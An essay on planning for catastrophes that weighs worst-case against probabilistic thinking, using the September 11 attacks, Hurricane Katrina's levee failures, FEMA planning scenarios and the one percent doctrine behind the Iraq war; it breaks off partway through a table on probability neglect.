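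Many ordinary people had already met the idea of using an airliner as a weapon, because Tom Clancy ended a best-selling 1994 novel with a pilot crashing a jumbo jet into the Capitol. Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that his worry about aircraft came more from Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analyzed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. People in aviation security, air defense and the White House did much of the thinking about that threat, and one prescient analysis came from a Justice Department lawyer who had become interested in the legal problems of shooting down an airliner.

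Even the people who worried most about an attack underestimated its scale. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke urged the national security adviser to imagine the day after a strike that had killed "hundreds" of Americans. Still, Lee Clarke is right on his main point, that the possibility had occurred to people whose job was to act on it and they did very little.

### The hindsight objection

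Investigators gathered all this evidence after they knew what to look for. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic account of why that matters in her 1962 study *Pearl Harbor*. She distinguished signals, the pieces of information that point to the attack that is really coming, from noise, the mass of information that points elsewhere.

An article from the Hoover Institution describes some of the signals that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A report in March warned of a possible surprise attack on Oahu. On 3 December officials in Washington learned that Japanese diplomats had orders to destroy their codes, and on 6 December the FBI saw consulate staff in Honolulu burning papers. But other information pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and false alarms had made officials less sensitive to warnings. Wohlstetter wrote that a signal is "always crystal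 clear" only after the event.

There was far more noise in 2001. Richard Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens, and probably hundreds, of thousands of warnings. Some reports that now look like signal were also noise. The 1998 report about the World Trade Center concerned Libyans, not al Qaeda. In December 1998 President Clinton was briefed that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners. An official who took that report seriously would have drawn the wrong lesson, that there was more reason to keep negotiating with hijackers.

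Richard Posner, a federal judge, made this kind of objection in a review of the Commission's report for the *New York Times* in August 2004, and then in several books. In *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005), he accuses the Commission of neglecting the scholarship on surprise attacks. That is too harsh on chapter 11, which quotes Wohlstetter and opens with a warning about hindsight. His other arguments are better. According to *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy* (2008), an Alberta Law Review survey of his work, Posner stresses that attackers choose the time, place and means, and that a country cannot be strong everywhere. Attackers might use germs against people or livestock, bombs on trains, or guns in a school. He also argues that analysts find it hard to treat something that has never happened as a serious working hypothesis, and that those who raise false alarms lose credibility.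 He opposed the Commission's plan to centralize intelligence partly because he expected it to produce a single consensus, whereas competing agencies might notice different things.

Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes Posner on what he calls a paradox, that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when it looks unpromising and the attacker is weak. The victim discounts such attacks, and they far outnumber promising attacks by strong enemies. Suppose there are a thousand such plots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%, but no single plot seems worth guarding against. This is another reason to take precautions that work against a whole class of dangers.

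The hindsight objection is therefore strongest against the idea that officials should have predicted this particular attack, and weaker against the complaint that they left airliners badly protected. It also has little force against the FAA paper of 1999, which included suicide hijacking in a list of only a few scenarios. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book warns of "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with dangers that are "familiar rather than likely". This describes the FAA, which was mainly worried about bombs on aircraft.

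### What a planner could have done cheaply

The 9/11 Commission listed several measures that a serious look at suicide hijackings could have suggested. The table combines some of these with details from *Counterterrorism Evolves*, an earlier chapter of its report that also discusses knives.

| Measure | Before the attacks | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Longer no-fly list | 12 names, while a State Department list held about 60,000 | Al Qaeda could send someone else |
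| Searches of suspicious passengers | Since 1997, extra checks on their checked bags only | Delays and fear of discrimination |
| Ban on small knives | Airlines allowed blades under 4 inches | Hard to detect without many false alarms |
| Air marshals on domestic flights | 33 marshals, all assigned to international flights | FAA thought it had domestic hijacking in check |
| Stronger cockpit doors | Rules required a locked door, but crews did not always comply | Crews would open it to save a colleague |
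| New instructions for crews | Cooperate, land and let the authorities take over | More danger in an ordinary hijacking |

The Commission thought that a stronger cockpit door alone would have made little difference. When people proposed reinforced doors in early 2001, the head of the security committee at the pilots' union replied that if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck, "I'm going to open the door." A stronger door would have helped only if crews also had different instructions. One FAA official explained that "suicide wasn't in the game plan", and under the agency's "Common Strategy" crews were to meet hijackers' demands and get the plane safely on the ground.

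New instructions would have cost little money, but they carried a risk. In the FAA's experience, the longer a hijacking lasted, the likelier it was to end peacefully, so resisting could get people killed for nothing. Suppose that resistance costs five extra lives on average when hijackers want to bargain and saves 500 when they want to crash the plane. If q is the share of hijackings that are suicidal, resistance saves lives on balance when

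500q > 5(1 − q),

or when q is above about 1%. The figures are invented, but they show why the FAA's judgment of "unlikely" could not settle the matter. A 2% danger is unlikely, and it is twice the break-even point. A long record of peaceful endings was no better as evidence than the tankers' safe voyages in Alaska. If one hijacking in a hundred were suicidal, a run of a hundred without a suicidal one would still occur about 37% of the time.

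A narrower rule that let crews bargain over anything except control of the aircraft would have reduced the risk further. Much seems to have depended on what people expected hijackers to do. Passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the hijackers crashed it in a Pennsylvania field before it could reach Washington.

### Learning from the disaster that nearly happened

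Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, has a method for finding such weaknesses earlier. Woo (2017), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, complains that people learn a great deal from disasters and very little from events that almost became disasters. He treats history as one version of what might have happened and looks for the worse versions. His method comes down to four steps:

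1. Take a real event that did little or no harm.
2. Change one condition for the worse.
3. Trace what would have followed and estimate the loss.
4. Estimate roughly how likely the change was.

Repeating this with different changes gives a table of losses, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives the near miss an expected loss, even if the actual loss was zero.

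Lloyd's *Reimagining history* (2017), which Woo co-wrote, gives the example of an Air Canada pilot who, approaching San Francisco in July 2017, mistakenly headed for a taxiway where four full airliners were waiting. He pulled up only 30 meters off the ground. If he had waited five more seconds, he would have hit one of them, in an accident that could have involved more than 500 passengers. If there was a 10% chance of a delay that long, and the crash would have killed 500 people, the incident had an expected death toll of 50, even though nobody died.

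Most people asked why the attacks of 2001 had happened, but Woo and his co-authors prefer to ask, "Why didn't this happen before?" It may nearly have happened in December 1994, when members of the GIA, an Algerian terrorist group, hijacked an Air France plane in Algiers and got as far as Marseille, where it stopped to refuel. An informant had told French intelligence that the hijackers meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, so commandos stormed the plane.

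Woo imagines that the informant had failed. Without the tip, the hijackers might have gone on shooting hostages until the authorities let them fly to Paris. In this scenario, the plane hits the tower, and the aviation industry rewrites its hijacking rules six years before 2001 to keep intruders from taking control of the cockpit. Woo estimates that the chance of this failure was at least 10%.

That 10% covers only the informant's failure. For the plane to hit the tower, the French also had to let it leave, the hijackers had to be aiming at the tower, and somebody had to fly the plane into it. If each of those had an even chance, the probability falls to a little over 1%. The 9/11 Commission thought the hijackers most likely intended to blow the plane up over Paris, and only possibly to hit the tower. An explosion over Paris would also have shown that hijackers may want to die, so the difference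 matters less for the hijacking rules than it seems to. The explosion required only that the informant fail and the plane leave, which has a probability of 5% on the same assumptions.

Woo relies on hindsight, since he chose the 1994 hijacking knowing what happened in 2001. An analyst in 1995 would have had many other near misses to work through. But there are far fewer near misses than conceivable attacks, so the method also works as a rough stopping rule, a test for which conceivable worst cases deserve preparation. It favors catastrophes that are one or two changes away from a real event. It will miss dangers that have never come close to happening, and an analyst who allows enough changes can get from any event to any disaster.

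The new rules in Woo's alternative history would also have had harmful effects that he doesn't discuss. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used the kind of reinforced door that airlines had installed after 2001 to lock the captain out of the cockpit, then flew into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Woo cites this crash as another danger that a near miss or an earlier case could have revealed, and mentions the later rule that two crew members must always be in the cockpit, but not that the door made the crash easier. A planner should apply the same four steps to the precaution itself.

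The method can also justify precautions that look wasteful afterwards. In 1976 the authorities evacuated part of the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe because they feared a major volcanic eruption, which never came. Critics long called the evacuation unnecessary. Woo cites a later study that estimated how likely the eruption had been, given the evidence at the time, and found that the danger justified the evacuation even though it severely disrupted the island's economy.

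Woo still starts from Clarke's question about what could happen, but the fourth step brings probability back in. A slide from a talk by Woo (2018), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, quotes the view that if the attack had been "reasonably conceivable on September 10, it would not have happened." The FAA had conceived of it two years earlier and called it unlikely, without asking how likely it had to be to justify new instructions for crews. If the informant in 1994 was right, at least one real hijacking had already been suicidal. A rate of one suicidal hijacking in a hundred would have reached the break-even point in the example above, before allowing for how common suicide bombing had become.

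## Hurricane Katrina, 2005

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans and turned away at the last moment. A year later, state and federal planners met to work out what would have happened if it had kept going. Woo recommends much the same exercise. The planners found that a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane, the middle of the five grades of strength, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of the city lies below sea level, and the levees around it would trap the water.

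Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005 and flooded more than 80% of New Orleans. *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* (Andersen, Battjes and colleagues, 2007) reports 1,118 people confirmed dead in Louisiana and 135 missing and presumed dead. Officials had imagined this catastrophe in detail, so Katrina shows how much it helps to imagine a disaster in advance.

### Hurricane Pam

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate homeland security committee's 2006 report on Katrina, traces how slowly the planners' idea became an exercise. Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000 and got no answer. A contractor started gathering information in late 2001 for $97,000, but FEMA reassigned staff to homeland security and the work stopped and started. When more money came through in 2004, the planners had six weeks to prepare. Emergency planners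 normally write a plan and then test it, but these planners decided to hold the exercise first and base the plan on it. FEMA thought their proposal too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other studies and plans already covered.

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge for eight days to deal with an imaginary Hurricane Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain and a storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, high enough to top the levees. Madhu Beriwal's company ran the exercise. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, told senators that her staff had projected 61,290 deaths, on the assumption that only 36% of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists would leave in time. (The Senate committee gives the projection as 67,000.)

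Two weeks later the company had a 120-page draft plan covering search and rescue, shelters, medical care, schools and debris. Then progress slowed again. Officials postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying them itself. FEMA's director took more interest after the Asian tsunami that December, when a colleague told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people.

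By late July 2005, workshop participants described themselves as "less than 10% done" with planning how to move people out after the storm. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA transport official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. The city had reserved buses but did not have enough qualified drivers, and no level of government made up the shortfall. The contractor delivered a hasty draft of the transport plan two days before Katrina arrived. The workshops never got to communications, security, or command and control.

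### The exercise and the storm

The table sets Beriwal's figures for Pam beside what happened, with the final row's count for Katrina from Andersen and colleagues.

| | Hurricane Pam | Hurricane Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Overtopped | Overtopped and breached |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
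| Buildings | 233,986 collapsed | 250,000 homes destroyed |
| Hospitals | 15% affected, across 13 parishes (counties) | All in New Orleans affected |
| Left before landfall | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | 1,118 confirmed, 135 presumed |

The projections were remarkably good except for the last two rows. Pam's figures work out to about one death for every twenty people who stayed behind. At that rate, with 80 to 90% of people evacuated, Katrina would have killed between 10,000 and 19,000. The evacuation accounts for most of the difference in deaths, but the scenario also overestimated the death rate among those who stayed by a factor of eight to fifteen.

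Beriwal thinks officials pressed for the evacuation partly because Pam had shown them how many people might die. She may be right, but she also credits accurate forecasts and news coverage, and the state had cut evacuation from the Pam exercise. Experience with Hurricane Ivan in 2004 probably helped more. Ivan had caused huge traffic jams out of New Orleans, and the state then rewrote its plan so that the coastal parishes left first and every highway lane ran outward.

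The evacuation worked for people with cars. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House committee's report on Katrina, found in its evacuation chapter that more than 70,000 people stayed in New Orleans, many of whom had no transport of their own. The governor and the mayor had adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but the mandatory evacuation order came only 19 hours before. The storm also came at the end of the month, when people on fixed incomes had little money left for gas.

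Pam's draft plan helped after the storm, but only as far as it had been completed. It called for a "lily-pad" rescue, in which boats and helicopters would drop people on the nearest dry ground and go back for more, while others took the survivors to medical centers. Crews did this and saved thousands. But without buses, many survivors waited for days on highways and levees without food or water. Two of the three medical centers the planners had chosen opened, and nearly 100,000 people passed through them. Beriwal has an obvious interest in the exercise's reputation, but the Senate committee agreed that the exercise had improved the response and could have done far more if the planners had finished earlier.

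Unlike Alyeska's plan, Pam's draft was no fantasy document, because its planners openly admitted that they had not solved the problem of transport.

### Why the floodwalls failed

After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to protect it against the most severe weather "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The Corps called this the standard project hurricane and made it the levees' design basis, the most severe event they were meant to withstand. The Weather Bureau had also defined a worse storm, the probable maximum hurricane, from conditions that were "reasonably possible", but the Corps did not design for it. The difference between "reasonably characteristic" and "reasonably possible" is close to Clarke's distinction between probabilistic and possibilistic thinking.

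The Corps designed the main system for a weak version of the standard storm, with winds of 100 miles an hour, although the Bureau's range for that storm was 101 to 111. In 1979 forecasters put the probable maximum winds at 151 to 160. Katrina's winds reached 161 over the Gulf, but it had weakened to Category 3 by landfall.

The Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006) reports that officials expected the standard storm once in 200 to 300 years. According to ENR's *Stopping Another National Disaster* (2006), by 2005 the same storm was expected more often than once in 100 years.

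Andersen and colleagues, a panel that the American Society of Civil Engineers formed at the Corps' request, complain that nobody checked what the probable maximum hurricane would do. They do not say that every levee should have been high enough for such a storm. Asking what happens when water comes over the top might have led planners to armor the levees against erosion, strengthen the pump stations and plan a fuller evacuation. Clarke's approach is valuable here because planners can limit flood damage even when they cannot afford to keep the water out.

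A tougher standard would not have been enough, because four floodwalls gave way before the water reached their tops. They were I-walls, thin concrete walls set into a levee where houses leave no room to widen it. Engineers measure the strength of such a wall by its factor of safety, which is the forces holding it in place divided by the forces pushing it over. The wall fails when this ratio drops to one. The designers aimed for 1.3 on the 17th Street Canal, below the minimum of 1.4 to 1.5 in the Corps' current guidance.

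Where the wall broke, the soil was also about a third weaker than they had assumed in their calculations. They also didn't foresee that the rising water would tilt the wall away from the canal and open a gap on the canal side. Water filled the gap and pushed on the wall much further down. The panel estimates that the gap cut the factor of safety by about 30%, which would lower a factor of 1.3 to 0.91. At one of the breaches on the London Avenue Canal, the gap cut the factor from about 2 to about 1.

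The Corps had seen a test wall lean by nearly 3 inches in 1985, and its researchers had modeled the gap in the late 1990s, but nobody rechecked the existing walls. Other errors made the flooding worse. Builders measured heights from the wrong reference level, so some canal walls stood one to two feet too low, and the sinking ground lowered others. Designing for a bigger storm with the same methods would have produced taller walls with the same weakness.

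### The standard since Katrina

The new system is meant to hold back a storm surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. Insurance Journal's *Army Corps of Engineers Completes Post-Katrina Protections in Louisiana* (2022) reports that Congress provided $14.5 billion for a 130-mile ring of defenses and related projects. According to Grist, the federal government paid the full cost of the rebuilding because it counted as a repair.

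The 1-in-100 standard is weaker on paper than the old one. Brookings' *Twenty Years after Hurricane Katrina and the failures of the federal levees* explains that Congress chose it because people needed that level of protection to get insurance and loans, not because anyone thought it was enough. The Lens' *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014) objects that Congress changed the system's purpose from protecting lives to protecting property. The current walls are surely better than those that failed in 2005, but the standard still leaves a 26% chance of a flood exceeding the 1-in-100 level during a thirty-year mortgage.

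Keeping even that level costs money because the ground keeps sinking. The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts* describes a plan to raise 50 miles of levee, mostly along Lake Pontchartrain, for $1.1 billion over more than fifty years. Louisiana's coastal authority has agreed with the Corps to start designing similar work across the Mississippi (CPRA, 2026). Local officials would like stronger protection, and Asteur en Louisiane's *La Nouvelle-Orléans étudie le renforcement de ses digues face aux risques climatiques* (2026) reports plans for a three-year, $3 million study of 1-in-200 protection for the east bank. That protection would cut the thirty-year chance to about 14%, but nobody has promised money to build it.

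### What preparation was worth

Clarke told the University of Chicago Press that Katrina was an easy worst case because it was "predictable and predicted". If so, an ordinary expected-loss calculation should have been enough to plan for it, without possibilistic thinking. This can be checked with the break-even formula.

FEMA had committed about $1.5 million to Pam by August 2005. Planners expected 61,290 deaths. If the plan prevented one in a hundred of them, and each life is valued at only $1 million, its benefit in such a storm would be $613 million, and it would break even if the storm had about a 1 in 400 chance of happening. If the plan stayed useful for ten years, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 4,000 a year. Andersen and colleagues put the chance of a storm like Katrina between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 a year. Even at 1 in 500, the plan's expected benefit was about eight times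 its cost.

Pam's projected death toll was far too high, but that doesn't excuse the officials who neglected the plan. If the plan prevented a tenth of Katrina's 1,118 confirmed deaths, it would break even at an annual storm probability of about 1 in 750, which is still below the panel's lowest estimate. The missing $15,000 would have been worth spending if the postponed session could save one life in such a storm. The panel made its estimate after Katrina, but the Corps' earlier figure of once in 200 to 300 years for its standard storm gives much the same answer.

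The calculation is less decisive for the levees. Direct damage to property and public works came to about $27.7 billion. A $14.5 billion system that prevented all of it would break even if the chance of such a storm was 52% over fifty years, or about 1 in 68 a year. That is within the panel's range but near the top. Counting deaths and lost jobs would lower the threshold, and counting upkeep would raise it. In 2004 an honest official could have doubted that such a system was worth the money, but not that the I-walls needed rechecking.

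Engineers routinely estimate the risk of failure for major dams, but before Katrina no one had done so for the New Orleans levee system. Under the guidelines for dams, a failure on this scale should happen once in 100,000 to 1,000,000 years. The New Orleans system failed once in 40 years. The panel concedes that dams and levees are different, since a levee system runs for hundreds of miles and has no spillway. The gap is still enormous, and it suggests that New Orleans suffered from too little probabilistic thinking.

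In its preface, the House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) contrasts Katrina with the September 11 attacks, which it calls a failure of imagination. Clarke accuses the officials in charge of a failure of imagination over Katrina too, but this is hard to reconcile with his own statement that engineers knew how to prevent the flooding. According to the Sun Journal (2005), federal experts considered a direct hit on New Orleans nearly as big a risk as a terrorist attack or a massive earthquake in San Francisco. Pam's scenario had water going over the levees rather than through them, but some of the Corps' researchers had foreseen how the walls could fail. The emergency response failed mainly because it lacked small sums of money and people to follow through. The levees failed because they were badly engineered and nobody had worked out how likely a disaster was.

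### Three remedies

Clarke advises us to "disorganize for disaster". He thinks command and control has never worked in a disaster and wants to put resources in neighborhoods, workplaces and churches, since the first responder is usually whoever is nearby. He would also widen the official definition of critical infrastructure, which mostly covers engineered systems such as power grids, to include undertakers in a big flu epidemic and first-grade teachers if a toxic cloud drifted toward a city.

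Katrina supports him on rescue, since Louisiana's wildlife officers alone saved more than 16,000 people. It offers much less support for local control of the flood defenses. The Corps had once proposed blocking the surge at the lakefront so that the canals would not need walls, but it dropped the plan after the Orleans levee district and the city's water board opposed it. In Jefferson Parish, the parish president sent the pump operators away for their own safety, and the idle pumps let the parish flood. The engineers' panel recommended putting a single body or person in charge of the whole system. His recommendation seems right for rescue and the panel's for the levees, because a neighbor with a boat can act alone, while a levee protects people only if every section holds.

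Charles Perrow, Clarke's co-author on the Shoreham plant, expects organizations to fail however people arrange them. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he advises shrinking the targets by having fewer people in dangerous places, smaller stocks of toxic and explosive materials, and less concentrated economic power. In the formula, this reduces L whether or not anyone knows p. Clarke has some sympathy with the idea, since he calls it hubris to have put New Orleans where it is. But moving a plant's chlorine is much easier than moving a city's people, who may have good reasons to stay and nowhere affordable to go. Congress also worked against Perrow's approach when it chose a levee standard that would make the area insurable again.

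The sociologists E. L. Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, who helped found the Disaster Research Center in 1963, are associated with the all-hazards view. Floods, explosions and epidemics differ, but all require people to give warnings, find shelter, move the injured and share information, so it makes sense to build a general capacity for these tasks and let people improvise the rest instead of writing a detailed script for each disaster. The House committee similarly concluded that the country must "stop waiting for the disaster that fits our response plan" and build a capacity that can grow as needed.

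Pam is a partial counterexample. Everyone already knew that people would need transport, but an official estimated the need at 5,000 buses a day only when given a specific flood and number of stranded people. Quarantelli also argued after Katrina that catastrophes differ in kind from ordinary disasters, because they disable local responders and neighboring towns at the same time. This is also a problem for Clarke, since the resources he wants to keep local may be under water.

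### FEMA's catastrophe scenarios

While Louisiana waited for its $15,000, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security were drawing up fifteen National Planning Scenarios. Twelve involved attacks, including a nuclear bomb, anthrax and nerve gas. The other three were a pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The list gave officials in different agencies the same disasters to plan for, but its emphasis on attacks reflected the events of 2001 more than the kinds of disaster that usually strike the United States.

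Craig Fugate, who took over FEMA in 2009, preferred to plan for a single extreme case, which planners called the "maximum of maximums". This imagined event combined the worst demands of several disasters and came without warning. It affected about 7 million people over 25,000 square miles, killed 190,000 in the first hours and left 265,000 in need of emergency care. FEMA used it to measure how much general capacity the country would need, not to predict a disaster. The government could not supply all of that capacity, so FEMA also planned to rely on businesses, charities and neighbors.

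This approach combines a worst case with the all-hazards view and brings Clarke's local helpers into a federal plan. Its weakness is that the size of the maximum is arbitrary. A planner could as easily have chosen 14 million people, and the scenario doesn't help planners decide how much of the resulting shortfall is worth paying to close.

A presidential directive in 2011 shifted national planning from the fifteen scenarios toward general capabilities, and FEMA began asking states and cities to choose which threats to plan against. The scenarios no longer seem to organize federal planning. It is less clear how much FEMA still uses the maximum of maximums in 2026. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of preparedness policy, intended to move it away from the all-hazards approach and give states and local governments a larger role. This is closer to what Clarke asked for, provided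 that those governments get the money as well as the responsibility.

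## Counterterrorism after 2001 and the cost-benefit critique

After September 2001, officials in Washington feared that the next attack might be nuclear. That November, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met in Kandahar in August with Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that Mahmood's organization once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons, and Cheney's advisers began discussing how likely it was that Mahmood had made al Qaeda a similar offer.

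According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al Qaeda build a bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response." Suskind called this the one percent doctrine. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes Suskind's account in the London Review of Books (2008).

Taken literally, the rule lets officials spend a hundred times what a precaution is worth. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, give $5 trillion as a possible loss from an atomic bomb at Grand Central Station in New York. By the break-even formula, a precaution that removed a 1% chance of that loss would be worth up to $50 billion. An official who treated the attack as certain would pay up to $5 trillion for the same precaution. Keeping watch on Mahmood costs so little that it is justified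 either way. The doctrine therefore changes the decision only when the response is very expensive, which is when officials most need to know whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

Cheney's 1% was also only the chance that the scientists were helping Al Qaeda. The group would still have had to obtain nuclear material, build a working bomb and get it to a city. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the chance of an explosion was about 1 in 800, and eliminating that risk was worth about $6 billion.

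Waldron complains that officials who follow the doctrine cannot rank threats. If they treat a hundred 1% threats as certain, they have a hundred top priorities, although on average only one of the threats is real. In 2003, soldiers repeatedly filled Grand Central Station because American agencies suspected that al Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in the pixels of ordinary photographs. The suspicion turned out to be almost entirely unfounded.

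### The argument for war in Iraq

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a National Security Strategy that called for attacking potential enemies before they posed an imminent threat. The strategy stated that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction." Any risk analyst could accept that sentence if "threat" covers both the likelihood and the size of an attack, but it comes close to maximin if "threat" covers only the size. In a speech that October, President Bush argued that the country could not wait to be certain, because the "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud. He also claimed "clear evidence of peril", so he was not relying on the worst case alone.

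*Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) argues that the administration had adopted the same precautionary principle it rejected in environmental policy. Bush had cited incomplete scientific knowledge as a reason to oppose the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and his head of regulatory policy compared the principle to a unicorn. Some of the war's opponents had also reversed their usual position on precaution. Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister and a leading Green, asked the United Nations whether any new findings justified so high a risk.

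Lawyers distinguish preemptive war, against an enemy who is about to attack, from preventive war, against one who might attack some day. International law traditionally allows preemptive war but not preventive war. In December 2004 a United Nations panel accepted that the danger of terrorists with nuclear weapons might justify preventive force, but only if the Security Council authorized it. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to decide this alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

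The administration also shifted the burden of proof, as strict versions of the precautionary principle require. Saddam Hussein had to prove that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and almost nothing he did could have proved it. If he handed some over, the Americans would suspect him of hiding more, and if he denied having any, they would accuse him of stonewalling. When United Nations inspectors returned in 2002 and found none, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said afterwards that the Bush administration had equated "unaccounted for" with "existing".

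American investigators later concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its capacity for such weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. The Senate intelligence committee found that the instructions to American intelligence collectors were based on the assumption that the weapons existed, and nobody had asked the collectors to check.

Iraq is a less straightforward example of the one percent doctrine than this history suggests. The director of the CIA had told Bush that the case was a "slam dunk", and Waldron thinks very few of those who believed the weapons might exist put the chance as low as 1%. (He also thinks the war's real purpose was to make an example of a defiant regime.) Officials who trusted the CIA were misled mainly by a bad probability estimate. But officials who think a 1% chance is enough for war have little reason to check whether an estimate of 90% is right.

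Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence observed that agencies that remember missing one threat may exaggerate the next. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, thought that analysts make bleak forecasts to protect themselves, because people are too relieved to complain when the disaster does not happen.

### Worst cases on both sides

Stern and Wiener take unlikely attacks seriously. In their example, a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people has an expected toll of 5,000 a year, which would justify considerable precaution. A war that eliminated this risk for ten years would save an expected 50,000 lives. By mid-2005, however, estimates of the civilians killed in the Iraq war ran from about 24,000 to 100,000 or more. The comparison is close even if Iraq was the only possible source of such an attack. If Iraq accounted for a tenth of the risk, the war would have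 saved an expected 5,000 lives.

Nobody knew those death counts in advance, but a bad war was as easy to imagine as a nuclear attack. In 2002 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that a war in Iraq would cost between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade. The high figure included the costs of a long occupation and damage to the oil supply. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said in February 2003 that the war might last six days or six months. In June 2005 he said the insurgency might last up to twelve years.

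Other possible harms were harder to quantify. Many experts had predicted that an invasion would help al Qaeda recruit. Iran and North Korea might also hurry to build nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Maximin cannot settle a choice like this. The worst outcome of leaving Saddam in power was that terrorists would get a nuclear weapon from Iraq. But if he had one, an invasion might have led him to give it to them. Both choices therefore had the same worst possible outcome, so a planner has to judge which one makes it less likely.

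Stern and Wiener propose weighing the "full portfolio" of a policy's effects. This means comparing the reduction in the danger the policy targets, and any other benefits, such as the end of a dictatorship, with the costs and any new dangers the policy creates. They don't expect a precise total and mainly want officials to leave nothing important out. Finding weapons in Iraq would therefore not by itself have shown that the war was right, because the war might still have done more harm than good. The absence of weapons also doesn't show that it was wrong to act on what people knew in 2003, although Stern and Wiener doubt that anyone did the analysis.

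Tony Blair, the British prime minister, made the worst-case argument more candidly than Bush did. In March 2004, with no weapons found, he conceded that the war's opponents might have been right that Saddam could be contained. But he argued that the consequences would have been far worse if they were wrong than if he was. Runciman (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle*, points out that Blair warned in the same speech against both erring on the side of caution and taking chances. Runciman writes that "such an argument can be used to justify anything," and Schneier makes the same objection to worst-case thinking.

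Runciman thinks there was a better argument for the war, based on comparing the dangers that people could estimate. Nobody knew whether al Qaeda was more likely to get weapons from Iraq, North Korea or Pakistan. But fighting Iraq was clearly less dangerous than fighting either of the others, and less dangerous in 2003 than it might be in 2013. Blair seems to have agreed, since his private explanation for targeting Saddam was "Because we can." Runciman believes Blair could not say so publicly without showing that he had weighed the risks of the aftermath, and there was little sign that he had. The argument is also weak because a country can be easy to attack without the attack making anyone safer.

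Runciman allows that a danger to all human life, such as a ten-mile-wide asteroid, might belong in its own category even if the chance of it were slight. He denies that terrorism is such a danger.

### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that worst cases appeal to people because strong emotions about an outcome make them focus on how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, which makes people think an event is more likely because they can easily recall an example. Someone who neglects probability may know that the chance is small and still act as if it were large.

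His main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001). They asked people to imagine a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some people the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

| | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
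|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A chance 99 times as large raised the payment 18 times for the cash penalty and by less than half for the shock.

There is another way to read these figures. Suppose that people would pay an amount d to be spared the wait for a possible shock, and an amount s to be spared the shock itself. Then

d + 0.01s = 7 and d + 0.99s = 10,

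which makes s about $3 and d about $7. The medians come from different people, so this is only an illustration, but it fits other experiments that Sunstein cites, in which people grew just as tense before an unlikely shock as before a likely one. Their fear ignored the probability, but paying to escape the fear could still be reasonable. Sunstein himself counts worry as a real loss.

Sunstein's own experiment concerned arsenic in drinking water. He divided 83 law students at the University of Chicago into four groups and asked them how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Half the students were told only that the risk was of cancer, and the rest read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". They chose from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein,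 2009) reports a repeat with 67 students at Harvard.

| Average payment (median in brackets) | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| Chicago, 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |
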